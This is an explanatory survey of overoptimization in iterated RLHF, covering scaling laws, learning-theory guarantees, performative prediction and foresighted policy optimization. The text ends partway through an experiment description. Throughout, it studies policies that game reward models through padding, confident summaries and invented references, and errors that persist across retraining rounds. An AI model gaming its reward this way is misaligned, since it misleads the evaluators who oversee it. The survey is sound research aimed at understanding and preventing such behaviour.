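# Overoptimization across rounds of retrained reward models in RLHF

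## How iterated RLHF works and what can carry over between rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to predict those comparisons, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. The reward model's predictions are imperfect, so enough optimization against them produces answers that score well but that people dislike, a failure called overoptimization. A common remedy, iterated RLHF, is to sample answers from the newly trained model, have people compare them, refit the reward model and resume training. Whether this eliminates overoptimization or only changes where it occurs depends partly on what carries over from one round to the next.

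### One round

A round starts from a policy, the language model in training viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In the first round, this is the SFT policy, a pretrained model that has learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers draw two responses to the same prompt, and a labeler marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The labeler preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

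The label doesn't record why one answer was preferred. The preferred answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and ended cautiously, and a reward model trained on many such pairs might reward any of these traits.

That model is the reward model: usually a pretrained language model whose output layer developers have swapped for one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the numbers to the labels:

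P(y₁ ≻ y₀ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁)))

The probability that a labeler prefers response y₁ to response y₀ depends only on y₁'s score minus y₀'s. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes nothing, and Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise labels can identify only score differences. If a feature adds the same amount to both scores in every pair, it cancels, so the labels hold no information about what the feature is worth.

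Reinforcement learning then changes the policy π to raise its expected score, minus a charge for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the SFT policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses that the trained policy π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the SFT policy π₀. If the trained policy makes a response 20 times as probable as the SFT policy did, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 that response loses 0.3 points of reward. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes many small updates.

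### The overoptimization curve

According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the learned reward model's score almost always rises as optimization continues. Quality by the true standard rises with it for a while, then often begins to fall.

Plotting that takes more human judgments of quality than researchers can afford to buy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human with a large, fixed reward model. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with both kinds of model. The gold reward stands in for human judgment. Coste and colleagues later added noise to the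 simulation by flipping a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time.

As KL divergence from the initial policy increases, the proxy and gold rewards at first rise together. Then the gold reward levels off, peaks and declines while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the gold reward curve. A policy that gains proxy reward with no gain in gold reward is already overoptimized, even if the gold reward never declines. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes true preference as eventually saturating or decreasing.

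The usual explanation for overoptimization is that the policy moves to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. Suppose the longer answer is always the better one in the training pairs. The reward model then rewards length itself, which does no harm among answers of ordinary length. But optimization pushes the policy toward answers longer than any in the training pairs, where extra length still raises the score but no longer improves the answer.

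More labels of the old kind would not fix this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why. Let Lₜ(θ) be the prediction error of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs drawn from the policy at training step t. Let θ₁ be the parameters that minimize error on pairs from the SFT policy, and θₜ those that minimize it on pairs from the current policy. Then, by definition,

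Lₜ(θ₁) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ)

and equality typically holds only at the first step. The argument supposes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgment everywhere, so the best fit depends on where the data lie. Even unlimited labels on SFT responses lead to θ₁, which is the wrong target once the policy has moved. Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the old pairs according to how probable the current policy makes them, which needs no new labels. Iterated RLHF pays for new labels instead.

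Gao and colleagues note that their simulation leaves out a further gap, between the labels and what people really want. The simulation treats a higher score from the gold model as better, so a trick that would fool human labelers counts as an improvement if it also raises that score.

### The loop and its three choices

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran iterated RLHF with simulated labelers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, they describe it as an algorithm with three points where the developer must make a choice. One pass through the algorithm is a round, which goes as follows.

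1. Draw two responses to each prompt from the policy that the previous round produced (in round one, the SFT policy). Labelers mark the better of each pair.
2. Choose which preference data to keep: the new pairs only, all pairs from all rounds, or a sample across rounds that keeps the total constant.
3. Fit a reward model to the chosen pairs.
4. Choose what to optimize: the newest reward model, or some combination of all the reward models so far.
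5. Choose the policy initialization, meaning the weights from which the policy starts: the SFT policy, the latest policy, or a point between earlier policies.
6. Optimize the policy, then return to step 1.

Formulations of iterated RLHF commonly keep all the data from earlier rounds. For example, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) defines each round's dataset as the previous dataset plus the newly labeled pairs. The compute needed to fit the reward model then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

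Combining reward models offers a different way to keep old information. Developers can average the scores of all the reward models, take the lowest score, or average the models' weights into a single model, which avoids running several at once. The difference between the mean and the minimum is important here. As Coste and colleagues explain, a mean gives no protection when one member of the group overestimates a response, since its high score still pulls the average up. With the minimum, one member that does not overestimate is enough. (Their groups consisted of reward models trained on identical data with different random seeds; in the iterated loop the members come from different rounds and have seen different responses.)

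For the policy's start, the in-between option of Wolf and colleagues is a weighted average of two sets of weights:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous trained policy

With η at 1 this is simply the latest policy. Smaller values pull the start back toward where the previous round began.

A fourth setting, the reference policy in the KL penalty, gets less attention. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses a fixed base model as the reference in its theory but notes that practical algorithms can use the previous round's policy instead. With a fixed reference, a policy that starts a round far from the SFT policy is penalized for that distance from the first step. If the reference moves, the penalty resets to zero every round, so the policy can drift far from the SFT policy over several rounds without any single round's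 change looking large.

### Three routes for one exploit

An exploit is a response pattern that a reward model scores higher than its true quality warrants. Suppose the policy from round one ends every answer with a confident summary. Among the SFT responses, answers with summaries happened to be better organized, so labelers preferred them, and the reward model learned to reward the summary itself.

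The example is invented but resembles real cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists padding and an authoritative tone among the features that policies inflate for reward. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, has a subcategory for verbosity padding. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which they saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

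Developers now collect new pairs from this padding policy and begin round two. Carryover is any effect of the old exploit on the new round, and it can happen in three ways.

The most direct route is through the policy's weights. If round two starts from the latest policy, the padding is there before the first update. The refitted reward model may no longer reward summaries, but unless it also penalizes them, nothing pushes the policy to drop them, and a KL penalty measured from the latest policy discourages dropping them. Even a reward model that gives summaries lower scores can act only on responses that the policy produces. Li and colleagues observe that standard online RLHF relies on the policy's randomness to try new responses, so a response with a very small probability may never come up. A policy that pads 999 answers in 1,000 rarely produces the plain answer that would score higher.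 Wolf and colleagues warn that if training continues from the latest policy, behavior from earlier rounds might be impossible to unlearn.

Retained data can also carry a mistake into the next round. If developers keep the round-one pairs, the next reward model is trained on the same misleading association between summaries and quality. The new pairs may counteract it if they include padded answers that lost to plainer ones. Old data can also preserve a correction. Suppose round two succeeds and the padding stops. The pairs for round three then contain hardly any summaries, so only the round-two pairs show that labelers disliked padding. If developers discard those pairs, the round-three reward model is trained on little evidence about padding either way, and the exploit can come back.

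The remaining route is through errors that successive reward models share. The developers could discard every old pair, restart from the SFT policy and still get answers that end with summaries, because the new reward model makes the same mistake. The error may come from the labelers, since people in a hurry can mistake confidence for competence, and each new reward model will learn that mistake from their labels. It may also come from a shared starting point. Wolf and colleagues start the reward model from the same base checkpoint in every round. If both answers in every new pair end with a summary, the summary cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, and its score then depends on the bias of the base checkpoint. Taking the minimum over several reward models does not help with an error that all of them make.

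Wang and colleagues suggest that policies and evaluators often come to share blind spots over repeated rounds, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining can reinforce these errors. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason why results from simulations with a gold reward model might not transfer to human labelers.

### Telling the routes apart

If the policy still pads at the end of round two, the padding could have come from any of the three routes. An easy check is to delete the closing summaries from a set of answers and have the round-two reward model score both versions. If the padded versions score no higher, the current reward does not explain the padding, and persistence is the likely cause.

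A firmer test is to train a policy from the SFT weights against that same round-two reward model. If the padding doesn't reappear, it was carried over in the latest policy's weights. If it does reappear, the reward model is reinforcing it again, and the developers can look for the cause by refitting the reward model with the round-one pairs replaced by an equal number of new ones. If the refitted model no longer gives summaries extra score, the retained pairs were responsible. If it still does, the error is common to both rounds.

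To isolate the effect of the policy's starting weights, the reward model has to stay fixed while those weights vary. In a full run of several rounds, the reward model changes too, because a policy that starts from different weights produces different pairs for training the next reward model. This mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of the data. For example, a comparison of policy initializations over four rounds can show which one ends with the higher gold reward, but not whether the difference came from the weights or the data.

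### What repeated rounds might achieve

Wolf and colleagues ask whether iterated RLHF resolves overoptimization, only postpones the point at which the policy exploits the reward model, or produces a cycle in which overoptimization returns in a different form each time.

In the first case, the padding disappears, nothing replaces it, and the gold reward no longer drops however hard developers optimize. In the second case, postponement, the gold reward still eventually falls, but at a greater KL divergence than before. A policy that padded after a short training run in round one now does so only after a long one. In the third case, labelers penalize summaries, the new reward model learns to penalize them too, and the policy switches to something the new pairs did not cover, such as inventing references.

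Resolution, postponement and replacement are hard to distinguish by gold reward alone. If the gold curve hasn't turned down by the end of a run, the problem may be resolved, or the run may have stopped before the downturn. Average gold reward also can't separate postponement from replacement, since the curve rises, peaks and falls in both cases. Telling those two apart requires reading the responses, or at least counting the summaries and the invented references in each round.

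## What scaling laws and learning theory predict for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues extended a scaling law for single rounds to repeated rounds. The extended law predicts that the gold reward peaks later and higher, then falls as it does in a single round. Learning theorists have proved the stronger result that repeated rounds can bring a policy close to the best achievable one, provided that the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy tries enough different responses.

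### The law for a single round

For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the law is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold reward gained since the start of training, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and log is the natural logarithm. The square root is convenient because, for small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to data. (This β has nothing to do with the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty.)

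The data came from the gold-model simulation, in which Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with no KL penalty. A single value of α fitted the curves for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased.

The law for reinforcement learning has passed a weaker test than the law for best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the curves, and checked only that a fit to the early part of a curve extrapolated to the rest.

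The slope of R is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd*. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold reward peaks at about 3.1 when d is 10.3 and falls back to zero at about d = 28.

### Splitting the distance into rounds

Now suppose developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds, refitting the reward model before each. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Each round then covers d/k and gains R(d/k), so the total is

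k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The developers gain an extra βd log k compared with a single round of the same length, as the table shows for the illustrative coefficients.

| Total distance d | KL divergence if distances add (nats) | Gold reward, one round | Gold reward, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 | 10.3 |
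| 41 | 1,700 | −4.8 | 12.4 |
| 80 | 6,400 | −25.2 | 8.1 |

With four rounds the peak is four times as far out and four times as high. Past it, the gold reward falls again.

The factor of four doesn't depend on the logarithm. For any single-round curve R, k rounds give k · R(d/k), which peaks k times further out and k times higher. The postponement therefore follows from the assumption that every round repeats the first. Measured from the start of its own round, each peak is still at 10.3, so developers who train for too long in round one and keep the same schedule will also train for too long in round four.

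The logarithm matters when rounds are very short. With d fixed, the extra βd log k grows without limit as k rises, which implies that developers could reach any gold reward by dividing the same distance into enough rounds. This is an artifact of the formula, whose slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues expect the law to break down below some minimum distance, and the iterated version above some number of rounds, but they don't know where. They also tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite and limits the total gain to αd for any number of rounds. They kept the original because the replacement extrapolated substantially worse.

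### Noise and unfamiliar responses

To explain why new reward models should help with β and not with α, Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients to different forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They link α to selection on noise, or regressional Goodhart. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z. The highest-scoring answers are then partly good and partly lucky. If X and Z are normally distributed, the expected share of a proxy gain that is real is

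Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of true quality, 80% of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true quality. The gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does, so noise of this kind can't explain a fall in gold reward. Refitting the reward model doesn't remove the loss, because the new model has its own noise and the policy selects on it in the same proportion. Over k rounds, k gains of αd/k add up to αd, the same as in a single round.

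On this interpretation, the β term mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, in which the reward model fails on responses unlike its training data. Refitting helps because the new reward model is trained on the current policy's responses. Each round therefore starts close to the reward model's training data, and the policy moves less far from that data than it would in a single long round.

Gao and colleagues offer this as an interpretation; they never measured the two effects separately. One of their examples shows that the division isn't clean. If length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, optimizing for length adds words but no information. They call this causal Goodhart and expect it to look like noise in their curves, which would put it in the α term, the part that iteration doesn't improve under their interpretation. But new pairs comparing long, empty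 answers with short, informative ones would correct this error, so iteration could improve α too if the policy produces both kinds of answer.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The coefficients plausibly change from round to round because they depend on the labels. In experiments with a 12-million-parameter proxy, Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though α and β didn't follow a simple trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same ones didn't. The need for new comparisons limits how many rounds a labeling budget can cover. If each reward model trains only on its own round's comparisons, a budget of 90,000 comparisons split across 45 rounds leaves 2,000 for each.

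The starting policy also changes between rounds. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that a better policy doesn't overoptimize sooner. But the larger policy had less to gain, and the same may be true of a policy entering its fourth round.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show whether the coefficients are holding steady across rounds. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of frozen "judge" models, which compared fresh pairs of stories from the current policy. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold model on human-written stories, but judges that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds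 of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 on a chess-style Elo scale and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The policy supplied new pairs throughout that run, but the judge was not refitted to gold labels on them, so fresh samples alone did not prevent the decline.

The assumption that distances add up is based on Gao and colleagues' observation that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root therefore grew steadily, as happens when a policy keeps moving in one direction. But a round that corrects an earlier exploit moves the policy partly sideways or back. If four rounds of length 10.3 went in unrelated directions, the policy would end up about 21 from its start instead of 41. The gains from the four rounds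 would still add up to 12.4, but it would be a mistake to compare them with a single round at d = 41.

KL divergence is also an unreliable guide to how much damage optimization has done. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training that replaces the KL penalty with a reward for randomness. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted without immediate collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at similar KL values. The drift in the two stable models was roughly linear in KL, so its square root did not grow steadily.

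The formula also assumes that damage to the policy in one round doesn't make the next round harder. If round one overshoots, the formula subtracts the lost gold reward once and then assumes that round two learns as easily as round one did. A policy that has learned to pad every answer may be much harder to improve, and continuing from the latest policy did badly in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. The policy also determines which pairs the next reward model learns from, so damage to either can harm the other.

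### More labels or newer labels

Repeated rounds provide more labels as well as more recent ones. A newer scaling law helps to separate these effects. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much gold reward a fixed set of comparisons can support. In their model, each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing any of the rewards. However the policy uses the labels, its gain is at most

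σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy far from its starting point needs information to choose well, and M comparisons contain only so much. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further can't help.

Extra labels of the same kind raise this ceiling only slightly, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. With p = 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 1.2 million raises it by about 5%. Under the law of Gao and colleagues, four rounds raise the peak by 300%. The two figures come from different models and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the number of labels alone can't explain the benefit that the older law predicts. That benefit would have to come from collecting the new pairs from the current policy's outputs. Aouad and colleagues exclude this by assumption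 and name adaptive collection of preferences as future work.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward grew in line with √(log M), which explained 95 to 99% of the variation. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some runs with noisy labels, but M and √M fitted much worse. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training a new one, so the law remains untested for PPO.

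### Why exploits could run out

The law of Gao and colleagues has no memory, since round four makes the same mistakes at the same rate as round one. Learning theory reaches a more hopeful result by letting corrections accumulate. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the true reward r* is a weighted sum of D known features of the prompt and response. The learner has to find the D weights. Let r̂ be the learned reward, π̂ the policy optimized for it, and π* the best policy under the true reward and the KL penalty. The shortfall of π̂ is then at most

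E over π* of [r* − r̂] + E over π̂ of [r̂ − r*]

The part averaged over π̂ is overoptimization, the amount by which the reward model overrates the policy's responses. New labels on those responses give direct evidence of this error. The part averaged over π* is the amount by which the reward model underrates the best responses. Sampling from the current policy may never reveal this second error, because training makes the policy less likely to produce responses that the reward model scores low.

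Xiong and colleagues therefore draw the two responses in each pair from different policies. One maximizes the learned reward, and the other is chosen to make the comparison as informative as possible without straying too far in KL divergence. A comparison is more informative when past pairs poorly cover the difference between the two responses' features. If n earlier pairs differed in the same direction, the uncertainty in that direction is roughly 1/√n. Each comparison with high uncertainty adds missing coverage, so the number of such comparisons has a limit proportional to D.

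If closing summaries are one of the features, enough comparisons between responses whose summaries differ will determine that feature's weight for every prompt and every later round. The next exploit has to use a different feature, and there are only D features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching a shortfall of ε takes about D²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many. The constant γ is smaller when larger weights are allowed.

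The guarantee requires about D log D rounds, where D is the number of features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the internal representation of LLaMA 7B, a small language model, which gives about 34,000 rounds, or more than 600 years at one round a week. This bound is for the worst case, and rewards that depend on few features would need far fewer rounds, but the result guarantees nothing about three or four rounds.

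It also guarantees only that some round, not necessarily the last, produces a good policy, and developers must use a validation set to find it. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact optimum for its reward model, with the KL penalty always measured from the initial policy. Because that optimum depends only on the reward model and the initial policy, the theory rules out one of the main worries about iterated RLHF in practice, that the effects of earlier rounds carry over through the policy's weights.

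### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee depends on a single set of weights being right everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues argue for reweighting old data on the opposite assumption, that the best fit changes with the responses in the data. If they are right, correcting the reward model for round two's responses can make it worse on round one's, and the policy may return to an old exploit or find a new one. Replacement can therefore happen even with unlimited labels if the model can't represent the reward. Even with a better model, labelers' consistent mistakes would count as quality under the guarantee, because r* is whatever explains the labels.

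Exploration is also difficult. Xiong and colleagues note that uncertainty has no exact formula for neural networks, so developers use substitutes such as disagreement among several reward models, or pairs drawn from different training checkpoints. The usual practice is to rely on the policy's own randomness, but Li and colleagues cite a proof that the number of samples this needs can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

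A popular alternative adds a bonus to the reward model's training, intended to raise scores for responses that the policy has rarely tried. Li and colleagues prove that under the standard KL penalty, a common form of this bonus reduces to a constant and so doesn't change the optimized policy. Under several other penalties, it favors responses that the reference policy already produces often. Their own version adds a correction that depends on the reference policy, so that the bonus favors rare responses instead.

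Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compute their bonus from the record of past comparisons, and it is larger for pairs that differ in ways the record covers poorly. They bound the total shortfall over all rounds, which is a more demanding measure than the quality of the best round. But they too assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume a diversity condition, under which the pairs sampled in every round must differ, on average, by some minimum amount along every direction in feature space. This condition fails if both responses in each pair come from a policy that ends every answer with a summary, because the pairs then never differ in whether they have one.

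## Why refitting a reward model on its policy's samples could entrench errors

In iterated RLHF, each round's labels provide new evidence about what learning theory treats as a fixed true reward, but the reward model affects which evidence is collected. Labelers compare responses sampled from a policy trained on the reward model, so an error in the reward model can distort the data that should correct it.

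### Models that change their own data

Researchers call this kind of feedback performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, and drivers switch to it until it is full.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a theory of retraining. A model with parameters φ gives rise to a data distribution D(φ). Developers refit the model to that distribution, deploy it and refit again:

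φₖ₊₁ = the φ that minimizes Loss(φ, D(φₖ))

Wolf and colleagues apply this to iterated RLHF, where φ stands for the reward model's parameters and D(φ) consists of prompts paired with responses from the policy optimized against that reward model. A reward model is performatively stable if refitting it on those responses produces the same reward model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if three conditions hold:

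- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters: it curves upward at a rate of at least m in every direction.
- The loss is smooth in the data: moving a data point by some distance changes the loss gradient by at most L times that distance.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model: changing the parameters by some distance shifts the data distribution by at most ε times that distance, with ε < m/L.

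Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/m. If that factor is one half, four rounds remove at least 93.75% of the initial distance.

A model with one parameter, φ, shows why the sensitivity ε matters. Suppose the loss is squared error, so the best fit is the mean of the data, and deploying the model moves that mean to 2 + εφ. Here m and L are both 1. Starting from φ = 0 with ε = 0.5, the successive fits are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. With ε = 1.5, they are 2, 5, 9.5 and 16.25. A stable point still exists at −4, but each refit moves the model further from it.

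### Whether PPO meets the conditions

The guarantee no longer holds if any of the conditions fails (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Wolf and colleagues doubt that the sensitivity condition holds. A small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy that PPO finds, so in general no suitable bound on ε is available.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a sense of the scale. That policy makes each response's probability proportional to

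π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If a refit raises one response's score by δ relative to another's, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy grows by a factor of exp(δ/β), where β is the KL penalty coefficient. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001 in their experiments, so a relative change of 0.001 in the score would multiply the ratio by about 22,000. A PPO run of ordinary length stops well short of this optimum, so actual policies react less sharply. A stronger KL penalty would also reduce the sensitivity.

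Neural reward models also violate the convexity condition. Gauthier and colleagues measured the curvature of a small reward model's loss at 81 points during training and found a downward-curving direction at each one. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the theory so that the data depend on a network's predictions rather than directly on its parameters. This suits reward models because two networks with different weights but identical scores would train the same policy.

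Retraining may still succeed. The conditions are sufficient for convergence, and the theorem does not establish what happens when they are not met. Wolf and colleagues' reward models improved over four simulated rounds.

When retraining doesn't converge, the result can look like one exploit replacing another. Imagine a reward model that can only reward answers for being longer or for being shorter, in a task where the best answers have 300 words. If the model rewards length, the policy writes 600 words. Labelers then prefer the shorter answer in each pair, so the refitted model rewards brevity and the policy writes 50 words. Labelers now prefer the longer answer, and the next refit rewards length again. The policy keeps alternating between two bad lengths even though every label is correct.

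Keeping old data in the training set can stop such a cycle. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems. In the length example, the pairs from long and short rounds would roughly cancel, so the reward model would settle at a stable but not very useful point where it is almost indifferent to length.

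### A stable reward model can still be wrong

Wolf and colleagues suggest that a performatively stable reward model would not be overoptimized, because it would still be optimal on the responses it brings about. But "optimal" here means only that no other parameters would fit those responses better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. At a stable point, the data never contradict the model, even though a better model may exist.

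If a policy ends every answer with a summary, both answers in every comparison have one, so the comparisons don't show whether raters prefer answers with summaries. A reward model that favors summaries can therefore keep favoring them after it is refitted on these comparisons, and the policy keeps padding its answers with them.

Gauthier and colleagues prove a more surprising case, in which every label is the response's exact true utility. Their "responses" are points y in space. True utility U(y) is highest at one target point and declines with distance from it. The reward model is linear, r(y) = w · y, and the policy pays a cost of (β/2)‖y‖² for moving away from the origin, which stands in for the KL penalty. Each round, the policy picks the best response to the current reward model, which is

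y = w/β

The policy's response y points in the same direction as the reward model's weight vector w. A training step on y therefore moves w along its own direction, which changes its length but not its angle to the target. If w starts 20 degrees away from the target, it will still be 20 degrees away after any number of rounds.

Under the proof's conditions, the process converges to a response that overshoots even the best point in its own direction. Without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training), the reward model's score for this response equals the response's true utility, so the model is accurate about what the policy produces but has no data on anything better.

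Choosing the reward model with the lowest error after deployment, known as the performatively optimal model, would not solve this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can achieve low error either by fitting the data well or by steering the data toward cases that are easy to predict. A reward model could therefore achieve very low error by driving the policy to write bad answers that are easy to rank.

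### The policy as leader

Gauthier and colleagues analyze the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds optimally. They treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower, since developers refit the reward model to the policy's outputs. Work on performative prediction usually treats the deployed predictor as the leader.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ*(θ) the reward model's parameters after refitting on that policy's responses. Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's average score minus its KL penalty. The leader's objective is

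F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

Changing θ affects F directly, through the responses, and indirectly, through the next reward model. The chain rule gives

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The product after it is the steering term, which standard algorithms such as PPO leave out.

Gauthier and colleagues show that including the steering term amounts to training on a different reward:

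r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

The response's influence, I(x, y), is how the reward model's parameters would shift if that response had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector g is the direction in parameter space that raises the policy's average score fastest. A response gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise the policy's scores, and a penalty if it would lower them.

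To see why this might help, suppose that each refit makes the reward model score everything the policy produces correctly. A padded answer may be overrated now, but once labelers have judged it, the refitted model will score it at its true quality. F then becomes true quality minus the KL penalty. Standard training uses the score from before the correction, so it moves the policy toward whatever is currently overrated.

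Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and that retraining on the exploitative responses reinforces those errors. They call this failure "alignment collapse" and attribute it to the missing steering term.

The derivation proves that standard training omits part of the gradient of F, but not that including this part improves the answers in general. F doesn't contain true utility and is connected to it only through the labels. If labelers consistently overrate confident summaries, maximizing F encourages the policy to keep writing them, because the next reward model will reward them too. Even with correct labels, the steering term can give a bonus to an overrated response if correcting its score raises the scores of the policy's other responses.

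### A correction for overrated responses

The exact steering term requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's loss, which is impractical for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues replace it with a simpler correction in a method they call foresighted policy optimization (FPO). They treat the matrix as the identity, consider only how training on a response changes that response's own score, and use the current reward model in place of the refitted one. For a reward model that learns true utility U by squared error, the correction is

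−(r − U)‖∇r‖²

The gradient ∇r shows how a response's score depends on the reward model's parameters. Its squared length measures how easily training on that response moves the score. The policy then maximizes r plus γ times the correction, where γ sets the correction's strength.

Suppose response A has a score of 5 and a true utility of 1, while response B's score and true utility are both 3. Let ‖∇r‖² be 1 for both responses, and let γ be 0.75.

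| | Score r | True utility U | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 1 | −4 | 5 − 0.75 × 4 = 2 |
| Response B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Standard training favors A, while FPO favors B. But if A's squared gradient were 0.4, its corrected score would be 3.8, and FPO would favor A too.

Rearranging the formula reveals how much information this version uses. With c = γ‖∇r‖², the corrected score is

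(1 − c) · r + c · U

At c = 1 this is the true utility. Developers who knew the true utility of every candidate response could optimize it directly, without a reward model.

Gauthier and colleagues therefore offer a "lookahead" version that estimates the correction without querying the true utility, which they call the oracle. One training step on a response, with learning rate η, changes its score by about −η(r − U)‖∇r‖². With η at 0.1, response A's score drops from 5 to 4.6. Developers can measure this drop, which is proportional to the correction, by scoring the response with the reward model before and after the step.

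For small steps, the estimate is exact only if the reward model has just trained on that same response. In practice it has trained on other responses, so the drop also depends on how the reward model generalizes. The lookahead version still relies on labels, so if the labels overrate padding, the change between checkpoints will favor padding.

For pairwise comparisons, the researchers replace r − U with the reward model's overconfidence, which is the probability it assigns to one response winning minus the true probability.

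### Tests on an artificial task and a language model

Gauthier and colleagues tested the version with known utility on an artificial task in ten dimensions. True utility peaked at 10 at one point and fell off around it. The reward model, a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, learned from numerical utilities rather than comparisons. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 steps and supplied five new samples. The reward model trained on the latest 50 samples, which covered ten rounds.

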